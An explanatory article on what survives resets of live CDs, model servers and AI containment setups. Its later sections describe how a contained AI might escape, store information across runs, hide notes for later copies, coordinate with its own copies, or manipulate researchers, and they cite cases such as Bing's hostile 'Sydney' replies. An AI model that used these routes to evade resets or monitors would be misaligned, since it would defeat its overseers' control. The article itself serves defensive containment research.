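# Booting AI systems from read-only images: what a reset guarantees and what survives it

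## What has to return to its starting state when an AI system is reset

A live CD holds a complete operating system and its programs, and a computer can start from it without installing anything. Users can't write to a pressed disc, so every restart loads the same software, and work that existed only in memory disappears. Operators of internet kiosks and public computers have long relied on this, restarting the machine so that the next visitor finds it as the last one did.

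People who run AI systems want something similar. Many of these systems are agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools that let them edit files, install software and log in to services. After a long task, or after an agent has done something it should not have, the operator may want to return the system to a *reset point*, a previously recorded state. The live CD provides one as a *boot image*, the file or disc holding the operating system and programs that a machine loads when it starts. An AI system is harder to reset than a kiosk because much of what shapes its behaviour is outside that image.

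### From power-on to the first answer

When a computer powers up, its main memory is empty. The processor begins with firmware, which is software stored in chips on the machine. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the boot process into six phases (UEFI is the standard that firmware on most current PCs and servers follows). The firmware carries out the first four. It initialises the basic hardware, prepares to check the programs that come next, brings up storage, graphics and networking, and chooses a device to start from. Then a small program on that device, the boot loader, loads the operating system. It hands over to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices and starts everything else. A boot image contains the boot loader, the kernel and the programs, and the firmware has already been running for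 a while before the machine reads any of it.

On a machine that serves a language model, one of those programs is the model server. It loads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, and answers requests. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how long vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, took to start a model of about seven billion weights on a machine that had never run it. The start took 74.3 seconds. Importing software libraries took 7.5 seconds. Launching a second process to control the GPU (the processor that does the model's arithmetic) and identifying the kind of model to build took another 17.2 seconds. Copying the weights from their files, the *checkpoint*, into GPU memory took only 6.9 seconds. The server then took 24.4 seconds to compile the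 model's code into instructions for the GPU and 12.6 seconds to run the model on dummy input to see how much memory would remain for conversations. Last, it recorded the GPU operations for one step of text generation so that it could replay them quickly.

To answer a request, the server breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the weights and produces the answer one token at a time. It keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a *key-value cache* to avoid reprocessing them at each step. The weights do not change. Kim and colleagues describe model state as "written once and only read afterwards". An ordinary model server does not learn from the conversations it handles, so anything that carries over from one to the next must be stored outside the weights.

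### Where state collects

| Place | What it holds | Does a restart normally clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Software in the machine's chips | No |
| Operating system and programs | Files on disk | No, unless the machine starts from a read-only image |
| Weights and adapters | Files on disk, with a working copy in GPU memory | The working copy goes; the files stay |
| Working memory | Running programs and the cache of the current conversation | Yes, unless someone has arranged to save it |
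| Agent memory files | Notes an agent keeps between tasks | No |
| Shared services | Databases, package servers, shared caches | No |
| Accounts and data on other people's machines | Messages, purchases, access keys, uploaded files | No |

Firmware is designed to survive a reset. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, explains that firmware is stored in nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. An operating system on an ordinary disk also keeps its changes, so a program that an agent installs is still there after a restart. If the system starts from a read-only image, changes go instead to an overlay, a writable layer on top of the image that is often held only in memory and so lost at restart.

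When an operator restarts only the model server, the new process loads the weights from main memory if the operating system has kept a copy there since an earlier read. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test on an eight-billion-weight model whose files take up 16.38 gigabytes. With the files already in memory, the server initialised in about 11 seconds, whether they were stored on a network drive or a local one. Without that copy, initialisation took 138.5 seconds from one kind of storage and 201.2 from the other. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) also measured weight-loading times with the checkpoint already in memory, and a model of 16 billion weights loaded in just under five seconds. To make the server read the weights from disk again, an operator has to restart the whole machine or clear the copy from memory.

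vLLM also saves its compiled code on disk when it starts, and loads it at the next start instead of compiling again. For the seven-billion-weight model, Kim and colleagues found that loading 34 megabytes of saved code cut 27.2 seconds from the start. The GPU runs this code, so a reset that restores the weights but keeps the old compiled code has not restored everything that determines the answers. In their own design, the first server to start a model publishes its weights and compiled code to memory that the whole cluster shares, and the other servers read from there with no checkpoint of their own. Restarting one of those other servers therefore does not correct a fault in what the first one published.

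An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing its main files. If operators name adapters in the command that starts the server, a restart loads the same ones. But vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documentation also describes a setting that lets requests load, remove or replace adapters while the server runs, and a replacement can keep the old adapter's name. It warns against using this setting in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Ending the process unloads these adapters but doesn't delete their files. With an optional plugin, the server searches a local directory for any adapter that a request names, so a file left there can be loaded again after the restart.

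By default, restarting an AI system clears its working memory. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, calculates the resulting delay on a laptop. When the server restarts, five agents with 4,096 tokens of history each lose their caches, which take 15.7 seconds apiece to rebuild, or 78.5 seconds in total. Shkolnikov proposes saving each cache to disk in compressed form, so that it survives both server restarts and device reboots and reloads in 577 milliseconds. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes keeping many such caches, one for each past session, as the long-term memory of a personal assistant. llm-d's *Offloading Prefix Cache to Shared Storage* gives instructions for putting them on storage that several model servers share, where restarting any one server does not clear them.

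Commercial services also keep caches. According to its prompt caching guide, OpenAI may hold encrypted key-value data in storage local to the GPUs. For its newer models, customers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and OpenAI may keep entries longer. Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation gives a maximum of one hour after last use for in-memory caches and 24 hours for extended ones. The service reuses an entry only when a new request begins with exactly the same content, and according to Microsoft this reuse does not affect the content of the answer. An old conversation does not enter a new one unless the application sends it again. However, OpenAI describes how someone could submit guesses and watch for cache hits to learn whether matching content had been cached earlier.

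Agent memory files are a more direct route because they are meant to carry information across sessions. They are usually plain notes, in a folder or a database, that the agent writes during one task and reads at the start of the next. If a malicious instruction gets into those notes, the model will read it again after a restart, even if the restart worked correctly.

The same holds for whatever the agent has put on a shared package server or in a database that other machines use. Rebooting from the image also doesn't undo the emails the agent sent, the purchases it made or the access keys it created in someone else's cloud. The operator has to find and undo all of these one at a time, often with the help of whoever owns the other machine, but a message can't be unsent once its recipient has read it.

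### Fixing a state and checking it

To compare a restored system with its reset point, engineers need a short way to identify long files. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, which is always 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. According to NIST's glossary entry for *hash function*, nobody can feasibly construct a file that produces a hash chosen in advance or find two different files with the same hash. Another NIST entry notes that changing a single bit of the file yields a completely different value, which makes the test stricter than the comparison to a fingerprint in one of the glossary's definitions suggests.

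That strictness causes problems for model servers. When Kim and colleagues had two servers compile the same models independently, the servers produced the same files in the same places, except for a few bytes that recorded timing measurements. Hashes of those files would differ even though nothing was wrong. An operator therefore has to either save one compiled copy and give it to every server, or delete the cache of compiled code at each reset and leave it out of the comparison.

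A hash identifies a file but not who approved it. To show who approved it, the publisher makes a *digital signature* by processing the file's hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, this lets the recipient verify where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher was right to approve the file.

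People describe boot images as read-only, write-once, signature-checked or measured, and these terms mean different things. *Read-only* means that nothing can change the image while it is in use, but an administrator may still be able to make the disk writable again or swap the file between restarts. *Write-once* media, such as recordable CDs, can be recorded only once and not altered afterwards, although somebody can replace the disc. Neither property involves any check at start-up.

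Secure Boot is the usual *signature-checked* arrangement on PCs and servers. The firmware holds a list of accepted certificates and hashes and a list of forbidden ones. It runs a boot program only if the program matches the accepted list and does not match the forbidden one. The boot loader then normally checks the kernel. With the standard settings, a publisher can change the software freely as long as each version carries an accepted signature, so Secure Boot alone does not tie a machine to one state. An owner who wants to allow only one kernel version has to customise the lists. Checking the rest of the image, block by block as the machine reads it, requires an additional mechanism.

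*Measured* boot blocks nothing. As NSA's *Boot Security Modes and Recommendations* (2019) describes it, the machine sends a hash of each component to a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which combines it with a running value:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, and a program that runs late in the sequence cannot feasibly return it to the expected value. Malware can still run on such a machine, but it leaves a trace in the record, which the chip can sign and send to an outside party in a step called attestation.

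### Known and clean

A *known state* is one whose exact contents are on record. A *clean state* is a known state that also contains nothing harmful. A system can be in a known state without being clean. NSA notes that signing authorities have mistakenly signed boot-time malware, which reached the public. If an operator built such a program into a boot image, its hash would match the record and its signature would verify at every start, at least until someone added it to the forbidden list. Each reset would work as intended and restore the malware along with the rest of the image.

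### Four questions for any reset

A claim that an AI system "goes back to its starting state" is really several claims, and they can fail separately.

1. What returns unchanged? A useful answer names the parts: the operating system, the weights, any adapters, the compiled code. It also gives the place each one comes from, since a copy left in memory is not the same thing as a fresh read from the image.

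2. What survives? Some of it is there on purpose, like an assistant's notes. Some is there because nobody thought of it, and firmware and caches are the likeliest candidates.

3. Who can check it? The operator's own screen is weak evidence. BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows boot loader, left machines indicating that Secure Boot was active and enforcing when the boot loader had in fact lost access to both lists, as NSA recounts. Secure Boot also has no means of proving its state to a customer or regulator elsewhere. That takes a signed record from the TPM or something like it.

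4. Was the saved state good? No hash or signature can settle this. Somebody has to examine the contents before they become the reset point, and with a model that means testing how it behaves, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code.

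## The live CD and its persistence options

Klaus Knopper, a German Linux consultant, first released Knoppix in September 2000, and it became one of the first widely used live CDs. Tails is a later live system for people who need anonymity online, and its developers treat any trace left on the computer as a fault. Both are now based on Debian, a general-purpose version of Linux.

### How Knoppix starts

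Knopper (2000), in *Building a self-contained auto-configuring Linux system on an iso9660 filesystem*, described a disc for people who wanted to try Linux or rescue a broken machine without changing anything on it. A standard CD held 650 megabytes, so Knopper compressed the system to between a quarter and half of its original size. Nearly everything on the disc is in one large file. Linux Journal's *Building Your Own Live CD* reports that one disc contained that file, a few pictures and a music track, but none of the folders of an ordinary Linux installation. By version 8.1, the disc held 11 gigabytes of data in about 4.2 gigabytes of space, according to Linux Magazine's *Klaus talks about some new features in the latest Knoppix*.

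The boot loader on the disc loads the kernel and a small temporary file system into memory. A script in that file system searches the CD drives for the Knoppix folder and opens the compressed file, which the kernel then treats as a disk. When a program needs part of a file, a driver called cloop reads the matching piece from the disc and decompresses it, so the machine never has to unpack the whole system.

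Programs also need somewhere to write. The 2000 version created separate disks in memory for `/home`, which holds users' files, and `/var`, which holds data the system keeps updating. In *Klaus Knopper answers your Linux questions*, Knopper recalls that before overlays existed, live systems had to copy every folder that had to be writable into memory and link back to the disc for the rest. An overlay instead makes the whole system appear writable. The start script of Knoppix 7.7, which a user posted to a Debian mailing list in 2017, joins the compressed file system to an overlay in memory or in a file, then starts the rest of the system as if from a single disk partition.

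### Reading, changing and deleting a file

An overlay file system presents two layers to programs as one set of folders. On a live CD, the lower layer is the compressed image and the upper layer is an area of memory that starts empty. Knoppix has used a driver called aufs for this, and Tails uses OverlayFS, which is part of the Linux kernel. The details below follow Brown's description of OverlayFS in the kernel documentation, *Overlay Filesystem*.

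When a program reads a settings file that hasn't changed since the machine started, the kernel looks for the name in both layers, finds it only in the lower one and reads the file from the disc. If both layers had a file of that name, the upper file would hide the lower one. When both layers have the same folder, the kernel merges the two lists of names inside it.

When a program opens a file to change it, the kernel first copies the file from the lower layer, which it can't write to, into the upper one, creating any folders it needs. The program then edits the copy. Brown calls this step *copy-up*. It happens as soon as a program opens a file for writing, even if the program then changes nothing, and it normally copies the whole file. A settings file takes up little memory, but a program that opened a 10-gigabyte file of model weights for writing would use up 10 gigabytes.

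The kernel cannot delete a file from the disc, so it puts a marker called a *whiteout* in the upper layer. While the marker is there, the kernel ignores the file of that name below it, so the file appears to be deleted but still takes up space on the disc.

The edited copies, new files and whiteouts are in memory, so switching the machine off discards them. At the next start, the script creates an empty upper layer, and the original settings file on the disc is visible again.

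Memory chips can hold their contents for a short time without power, long enough for someone with physical access to read them. The next start doesn't use those contents, so the reset still works, but any secrets in them could be exposed. Tails' specification, *Design*, therefore requires the system to erase memory at shutdown. An outside audit found that the first version erased only unused memory, which left the contents of the overlay recoverable. Tails now empties the overlay and overwrites memory as the kernel frees it, but this still misses some of the kernel's own memory.

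### What the disc guarantees

A pressed or finalised disc guarantees that the files on it are the same at every start. Anyone can check this by reading the whole disc on another computer and comparing its hash with the publisher's. Tails also requires that outsiders be able to build the same image from its published source code, so they can check that the image matches both the code and the publisher's hash.

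The guarantee does not extend to the rest of the computer. Knopper's 2000 paper recommends the disc for security checks on a customer's network, because without permanent storage "no sensitive information can be written or exposed accidentally". But the paper also describes a start script that uses any swap partition it finds on the hard disk. Linux moves data from memory into a swap partition when memory runs short, so a password could end up on the customer's disk. Tails disables the command that turns on swap by replacing it with a dummy, and doesn't open the computer's own disks unless the user asks it to.

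A user can get access to the computer's internal disk by setting an administration password when Tails starts. Tails' *Accessing the internal hard disk* warns that malware in a compromised session could then install itself on the computer's usual operating system. Restarting from the disc gives a fresh copy of Tails, but the malware stays on the internal disk and runs the next time somebody starts the computer normally. In the Knoppix of 2000, an intruder didn't need a password, because the automatically logged-in user was also the administrator.

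The reset guarantee does not cover firmware either. Tails' *Reducing risks when using untrusted computers* says that no operating system can protect against an attack on the firmware it depends on. A live system can also leave data in firmware by accident. The release notes for Tails 6.15, which TechSpot reproduces, list a fix to stop Tails from storing data in firmware variables when it crashes.

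### The same faults at every start

A live CD's flaws stay on it because the disc never changes. *KNOPPIX 9.1* (2021), a release page, lists Linux kernel 5.10.10, and a disc burned from that release will use that kernel every time it boots. If an intruder gets in through a flaw in the browser, a restart removes whatever they installed but leaves the flaw. They can exploit it again, by hand or with an automated program, as soon as the machine is back online.

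Users can install a corrected program during a session, but the correction is stored in the overlay and lost with everything else there at restart, so they have to reinstall it each time. The specification behind Tails recommended preventing anyone from changing program files, even temporarily. Tails' developers chose not to follow that recommendation, partly so that technically able users could protect themselves from a serious flaw until the next release.

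According to Tails, the average user "quite rarely thinks about upgrading" and is often content to run an old version with well-known security problems. Tails therefore checks for known problems after login and warns the user. A permanent fix requires either a new disc or a writable medium, which an intruder may also be able to change.

### Ways of keeping changes

Losing all changes at every restart is inconvenient for daily work, so live systems offer several ways to keep data between sessions. The table assumes that an intruder has taken control of a running session and wants to remain in the system after a restart.

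| Option | What the system keeps | What an intruder can keep | How to get back to the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay file or partition | Every change to the whole system | Anything, including altered programs and startup scripts | Delete the overlay |
| Saved home folder | The user's documents and settings | Documents, browser add-ons, scripts that run at login | Delete the saved folder |
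| Tails' Persistent Storage | Folders and settings the user selects, in encrypted form | Anything in the selected folders, and extra software | Start without unlocking it |
| Full installation to USB | Everything | Anything | Reinstall |
| Remastered disc | The system as it was when someone made the new image | Anything already in the system at that moment | Return to the older disc |

**Overlay file.** Knoppix can keep its upper layer, the overlay, in a file on a USB stick instead of in memory. The page for *KNOPPIX 6.0 / ADRIANE 1.1* presents this as an advantage because users can change "even the boot system and startup scripts", but an intruder can change them too. The compressed image below stays intact, so its hash still matches the published one while the machine runs altered programs from the overlay. To find the change, the owner also has to examine the overlay.

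Owners may not realise that they have an overlay. *KNOPPIX 9.1* describes a single image that people can burn to a DVD or copy to a stick. The image contains an empty four-megabyte partition, which is invisible and useless on a DVD. On a stick, Knoppix expands the partition to fill the free space and uses it as a writable overlay, so changes survive a reboot from the stick but not from the DVD. Debian's live system needs only a small settings file to make changes persist. The documentation for liveng, which builds live USB systems, gives the line `/ union`, which makes the entire file system persistent.

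*KNOPPIX 6.4.4 / ADRIANE 1.3* adds optional encryption of the overlay file. This keeps a thief from reading the file on a stolen stick, but it doesn't protect against an intruder in a running session, because the system has already unlocked the file.

Earlier versions of Knoppix could save only the user's home folder to a hard disk or USB stick, while the system's programs still came from the disc. Fewer of an intruder's changes survive a reboot this way, but Linux runs certain files in the home folder when the user logs in, and an intruder can add commands to them. Those commands run with the user's rights, which on an early Knoppix disc were the administrator's.

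Tails' *What are we trying to achieve* explains how Tails limits what it saves. The user creates the Persistent Storage, an encrypted partition in the free space of the USB stick, and chooses what to save there, such as a documents folder or the email program's settings. If the user enters the passphrase at startup, Tails connects each saved folder to its usual place in the file system. The operating system itself still comes from the image. By default, Tails turns on the documents folder and a feature that reinstalls a saved list of extra software at each start.

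An intruder can leave files in any selected folder, so the developers had to prevent those files from giving the intruder control of the whole system. In one attack they describe, the intruder saves a file called `sudoers` in the documents folder, turns the feature off, and replaces the folder with a link to `/etc`, where Linux keeps its system settings. When Tails turns the feature back on, it follows the link and puts the intruder's file where Linux looks up who may act as administrator. To prevent this, Tails accesses these folders through a path where the kernel does not follow links.

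Unlocking the storage is optional, so the owner can troubleshoot by starting Tails without it. If a problem then disappears, the cause is probably in the saved files. Tails' *Persistent Storage* describes the user's passphrase as often the weakest point of the encryption. As with Knoppix, the encryption protects the storage only while it is locked.

**Full installation to USB.** A USB stick can also hold an ordinary installation, with no read-only image underneath. Updates and new programs survive a reboot, but so does anything an intruder adds, and the owner can only reset the system by reinstalling it. Linux Magazine's *On the DVD* notes that Knoppix could briefly be installed this way but no longer supports it.

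The owner of a read-only system repairs known faults permanently by remastering, which means building a new image that includes the changes and burning it to a new disc. If the owner builds the image from a system that someone has already tampered with, each boot from the new disc will start from the same known state, but that state will include the tampering.

Customizing Knoppix does not always require a full rebuild. Linux Journal's *Remaster Knoppix without Remastering* describes adding a short script, `knoppix.sh`, to the folder that holds the compressed file. Knoppix ran the script at startup, which started a web server and captured a picture from a webcam every minute. The Linux Magazine article on version 8.1 confirms that Knoppix also runs such a script from a USB stick. An intruder could add one to the stick during a session, and deleting the overlay would not remove it, because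 the script is outside the overlay.

### Why a USB stick is weaker than a finalised CD-R

*KNOPPIX 9.1* says that when someone copies the Knoppix image directly to a stick, the main partition is read-only because it uses ISO 9660, the file system used on CDs. The stick itself still accepts new data. The suggested command for installing the image, `dd`, writes to the stick block by block, regardless of its file system, and a program with administrator rights can do the same to the stick the machine started from. The release page's preferred method, a tool called flash-knoppix, puts the compressed file on an ordinary writable partition, where it is even easier to replace.

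*Critical security fixes*, which the Tails project published in January 2025, describes flaws found in an audit by the security firm Radically Open Security, including one that could have let an intruder's code survive a restart. The flaw was in the program that installs upgrades, which has more rights than the ordinary user. According to the Tails bug report, the auditors put an altered copy of a software library in their working folder and started the upgrader from there. The upgrader loaded their copy, which gave them its rights. An intruder could have used those rights to install a malicious upgrade on the USB stick and, from the next start, run any code as administrator.

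The intruder first needed control of an application in Tails. The developers believed that the browser was too tightly confined for this but that the email program would probably work, and they knew of no attacks on actual users. An automatic upgrade would normally have removed the malicious one, but the intruder could turn automatic upgrades off, leaving only a manual upgrade or a reinstallation. Turning off the Persistent Storage would not have helped, because the malicious upgrade was part of the system. The upgrade could not have been written to a finalised DVD. But Tails has an upgrade program so that people using USB sticks can get fixes quickly, which a DVD does not allow.

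Some USB sticks have a hardware switch that blocks writes in the stick's own electronics, which protects the contents almost as well as a disc does. The sliding tab on an SD card gives weaker protection because the card reader has to enforce it. An unlocked stick can also be altered by any other computer it is plugged into, which is why Tails advises against plugging in a Tails stick while another operating system is running.

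A CD-R stores data as marks that a laser burns into a layer of dye, and the drive cannot reverse them. Once the disc is finalised, drives will not add more data to it. Someone with physical access can still scratch the disc or swap it for another, but an intruder on the network can do neither. A CD-RW offers less protection because its recording layer can be erased and reused.

A CD-R that the owner has not finalised can take further *sessions*, blocks of data written after the existing ones. Each session has its own table of contents, and computers normally use the latest. A new session can list a changed file under an old name, or leave a file out, without altering the data already burned. Puppy Linux, another live system, uses this to save a user's files and settings to the disc it started from and load them next time. If the drive can burn discs, an intruder can save changes the same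 way. The older sessions remain on the disc, so the owner can check them to see what changed, which is impossible once someone has overwritten a USB stick.

### Putting a model on a disc

An AI system's weights never change in use, which seems to suit them to a write-once disc. The difficulty is their size. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, needs

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 GB

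A 140-gigabyte model would need 200 CDs of 700 megabytes, 30 DVDs of 4.7 gigabytes, or two of the largest write-once Blu-ray discs, which hold 128 gigabytes each.

Loading would be slow. The base speed of Blu-ray is 36 megabits, or 4.5 megabytes, per second, at which the model would take more than eight and a half hours to read. A drive that kept up four times that speed would read 18 megabytes per second:

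140,000 MB ÷ 18 MB per second ≈ 7,800 seconds, or about 2 hours 10 minutes

This leaves out the time to change discs. An operator could not reset such a server every hour, because it would still be loading when the next reset was due. Even the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, about 14 gigabytes, would take 13 minutes to load, whereas the server Kim and colleagues measured copied a model of that size into GPU memory in seconds.

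Rounding each weight to one byte would halve the 70-billion-weight model to 70 gigabytes, which fits on one disc and loads in about 65 minutes. But rounding can change the model's answers, so the operator would have to test the smaller version separately.

The disc could instead hold the operating system and a SHA-256 hash of the weights, which takes 32 bytes. The weights would stay on a fast ordinary drive, and a program from the disc would check them against the hash before the server loaded them. If someone had altered the file, the server would not start. But the disc could not restore the original weights, so the operator would also need a good copy stored somewhere the intruder could not reach.

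## Proposals to return an AI system to its starting state between runs

A live CD protects a computer from intruders and careless users. Some AI safety researchers want a similar reset for a harder case, in which the program itself may try to leave something behind for its next run. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, when the tests needed to find out whether it is safe may themselves be dangerous.

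Their example is a hypothetical AGI trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside such a game and set the score to the largest number its four-byte field can hold, and an AGI could find the same bugs. If the test software copied the score into a larger field, the AGI could raise it further by breaking into the computer that runs the game. It would then be running its own code on a server, even though the only goal it was given was a high score.

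### Secure reset

Babcock and colleagues propose a *container*, extra software that keeps an AGI within limits its developers have set. One of their six requirements is *secure reset*, which means that researchers must be able to restore the hardware to "a pristine state" after a test. In particular, the AGI must never have access to a device that would let it rewrite firmware, which survives a reset of the disk.

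Secure reset depends on three of their other requirements. One is that the AGI must have no way to store information between tests, and they mention free disk space as a place it might use. An operating system usually deletes a file by marking its space as available, which leaves the data on the disk. If researchers reset a machine by deleting the old files and copying in new ones, the next AGI may still be able to read what the last one wrote.

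Researchers must also isolate tests from each other. If two AGIs run on neighbouring machines and only one is reset, it can get back any information it passed to the other before the reset. Researchers therefore have to block all communication between the machines or reset them together.

Finally, runs must be reproducible, meaning the same inputs give the same result. Any randomness has to come from a recorded seed, the number that starts a random number generator, and not from variations in software timing. Reproducibility also lets researchers test the reset. If a rerun with the same inputs and seed gives a different result, either something survived or the researchers did not fully control the conditions. A matching result is weaker evidence, because a hidden program could stay inactive during the check. Model servers complicate this test because they often process several requests together.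 The size of the group can change how the GPU rounds its arithmetic, so answers can differ even after a perfect reset.

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements. Virtual machines, which run one operating system inside another, can prevent a program from reaching firmware, but security researchers were still finding flaws that let programs break out of them. GPUs were a particular concern because their firmware is complex and they share memory with the host computer, without the protections that ordinary processors have.

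### Keeping an AI from learning about its researchers

A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) added a recommendation to prevent the AI from accumulating information about the researchers testing it from one run to the next. The paper classes this as "medium containment", meaning that it adds some burden but not enough to make a laboratory fall behind its competitors. Virtual machines and firewalls count as light containment, while limiting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers is an example of heavy containment.

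An AI could persuade or trick someone into letting it out. Over many conversations, it could learn who has authority, what each person cares about and which arguments have failed. If researchers reset it after each run, it has to start again with people who may remember its earlier attempts.

Babcock and colleagues argue that hiding information from a contained AI is more practical than keeping secrets in ordinary security work, because researchers control everything it learns from. Developers have less control over what today's language models learn, because they train them on large parts of the public web, including researchers' papers, interviews and forum posts. A model's weights may therefore contain information about the people testing it, and a reset does not remove it.

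The guidelines also recommend intrusion detection, which shuts the AI down if code runs where it should not. One stated benefit is that the AI loses any progress towards breaking out. This works only if researchers restart the AI from its original state, because an AI resumed from the moment of the shutdown still has whatever it had learned.

### Starting every task from the same state

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) describes a "checkpoint/restart" policy in which operators save a copy of an AI system and begin each task from that copy. He assumed that people would put very capable systems to work before they could understand what was inside them, so he looked for ways to control what information enters a system and how much of it stays. A request to design an aircraft part might reveal something about the client or the outside world, but the system would not carry that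 information into the next task. Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since a system that always starts in the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

Contributors to online AI safety forums later proposed similar AI services, which they called "stateless". They borrowed the term from large websites, which run partly on small programs that keep no data from a request after answering it. In the AI version, the weights are frozen, and the service returns an answer and erases all intermediate values, so it ends each task in the state it started in. It might check the next five minutes of treatment for a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, assess the structure of a building with no trace of the patient's data. A bricklaying robot would return to its initial state after each wall.

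Supporters would also remove unnecessary details from each request, such as the date and the sender's name, so the model would have less information for telling whether it was being tested or in real use.

Language models already partly return to their starting state between runs because their weights do not change during use, but the service around them may still keep caches and notes.

### Why a system without memory might not carry out a long plan

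The case for these resets rests on a simple argument. The output of run number *n* depends on three things:

outputₙ = f(W, inputₙ, seedₙ)

The model's weights are the same in every run. If nothing from one run reaches the input of the next, nothing the system did or learned in the first can affect the second, so any plan has to begin and end within a single run.

Remembering earlier runs can make a large difference. Suppose an AI can leave its container only by entering a code, one digit at a time. It learns at once whether each digit is right, and a monitor ends the run after ten wrong guesses. An AI with memory keeps the digits it found in earlier runs, while one without memory has to find them all in a single run, trying the possibilities in a new random order each time.

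| Length of code | Runs needed with memory | Average runs needed with a reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 3 at most | about 5 |
| 6 digits | 6 at most | about 200 |
| 10 digits | 10 at most | about 108,000 |

The reset gives a great deal of protection when escape takes many steps, but little when it takes a few easy ones. However, a busy commercial service could complete 108,000 runs in a day, and each run is another chance to escape.

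The argument also doesn't cover what happens within a run. One participant in the forum discussions asked why storing nothing should limit a system's behaviour. Within a run it doesn't, since an agent with the right access can delete a database in its first minute. Some supporters reply that a system has no reason to seek power if it has no running total to increase, such as money earned. That is less convincing, because a model's aims come from its training, which could lead it to pursue results that come long after its own run has ended.

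### Identical weights can reach the same plan again

A reset removes what the system has learned since it started but restores the weights exactly. If a plan follows from the weights and the kind of situation the model is in, the model can work it out again in each new run, just as the flaws on a live CD return at every start.

Such a plan can make progress even if no run has information about the others. One forum participant imagined a chatbot trained to be helpful that regards its own wider use as good for people. Thousands of users and some managers at the company that makes it separately ask it for advice, and each time it recommends relying on it a little more. It remembers none of these conversations, but its use grows as people follow the advice.

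Copies might also coordinate by predicting each other. A model could leave work for a later run wherever it would look itself, since the later run has the same weights. Critics of plans to have AI systems check each other's work argue that very capable systems could cooperate this way without messages. Supporters answer that operators should use many different models and give each one different information. This would make prediction harder, but it is a separate safeguard from the reset, which makes successive runs as alike as possible. Both sides argued from theory and did not settle how capable a model would have to be to coordinate this way.

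### Notes outside the machine

The argument from lack of memory assumes that no output from one run becomes input to a later one. This is hard to ensure when a system can act on the world. An agent can leave a comment in a program, a file in a shared folder or a post on a website, and a later run may read it. This happened in 2026 with OpenAI agents whose sandboxes shared a package server.

Information can also survive a reset in records that other people write. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept no memory between conversations but could search the web. It could find other people's accounts of how a user had revealed its internal name, Sydney, and then respond to that user with hostility.

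Supporters of stateless services want to limit outputs to fixed formats with no spare fields, to make hidden messages harder to place. This may suit a service that returns a few measurements, but it is much less suitable for a coding agent, whose output is a program of thousands of lines. The next run has to read that program to continue the work, so the operator could remove every possible hidden message only by discarding the program.

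### Useful work often needs memory

Operators also carry information forward on purpose. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) lists the problems with not doing so. The hardware repeats similar calculations for every query, and in a long conversation or task, the application must resend the whole history each time. As the history grows, the model makes more errors in using it.

In 2023, supporters of stateless services could cite GPT-4, which kept nothing between requests from software developers. Consumer products have since moved away from this. Willison, a software developer, describes how ChatGPT automatically adds details of previous conversations to the start of every new one, including a dated list of recent conversations with their topics and some of the user's messages. The list omits the model's replies, which makes it harder for the model to use the list to pass notes to itself.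 Willison likes to begin each chat with a "clean slate" and worries that this feature will interfere.

Drexler suggested a compromise for engineering work. Each task would still begin from the fixed state, but a separate component, the curator, would save designs that were new and performed well enough. It would store them in a compact standard form for later tasks to look up. The system would build a catalogue of designs without storing its conversations with clients. A harmful design could still enter the catalogue, so somebody would have to check what the curator accepts. Drexler says that his techniques cannot ensure safety, because people could combine several limited systems into one with broad and effectively unconstrained abilities.

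Competition may determine how much memory operators allow. If one system with a long memory achieves far more than a group of stateless ones with the same computing power, organisations that insist on resets will fall behind. One supporter of stateless services accepted this in a forum discussion but guessed that the advantage would be less than twofold.

### What read-only boot media would add

None of these proposals specifies read-only boot media. In both papers, Babcock and colleagues ask only for properties that such media could help provide, and the tools they discuss are mainly virtual machines and other software barriers. Drexler asks for a fixed initial state but does not say where to store it. The forum proposal is to freeze the weights and erase working data, also with no medium specified.

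A read-only image that also held a hash of the weights could provide much of this fixed state, but it would not cover the firmware or any notes stored on other machines. It also could not show that the starting state was safe. Drexler's plan requires a safe starting state, for which he relies on operators having a "non-problematic" checkpoint from early in development.

Rebooting is also far too slow for a service that is meant to erase each request's data within milliseconds. Kim and colleagues' server took over a minute to start, even with a fairly small model. Software would have to erase the data between requests. A daily or weekly reboot could undo any tampering with that software on the machine's disk.

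Between reboots, an attacker or the AI itself might still change programs in memory. Babcock and colleagues recommend several projects, including a tool that would inspect a paused or running virtual machine for code that is not on an approved list. They note that the tool would have to handle languages that generate machine code as they run. Model servers also generate code when they compile a model for the GPU, so a list made only from the files on the boot image would omit some legitimate code.

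## Server images that are checked each time they are read

Finalised discs are too slow for a data centre and too awkward to replace there, so cloud servers keep their operating systems on ordinary drives, which an intruder with enough access can rewrite. With some current Linux images, the machine checks data against a recorded hash when reading it from the drive. An intruder can still alter the image, but the machine will not use the altered part.

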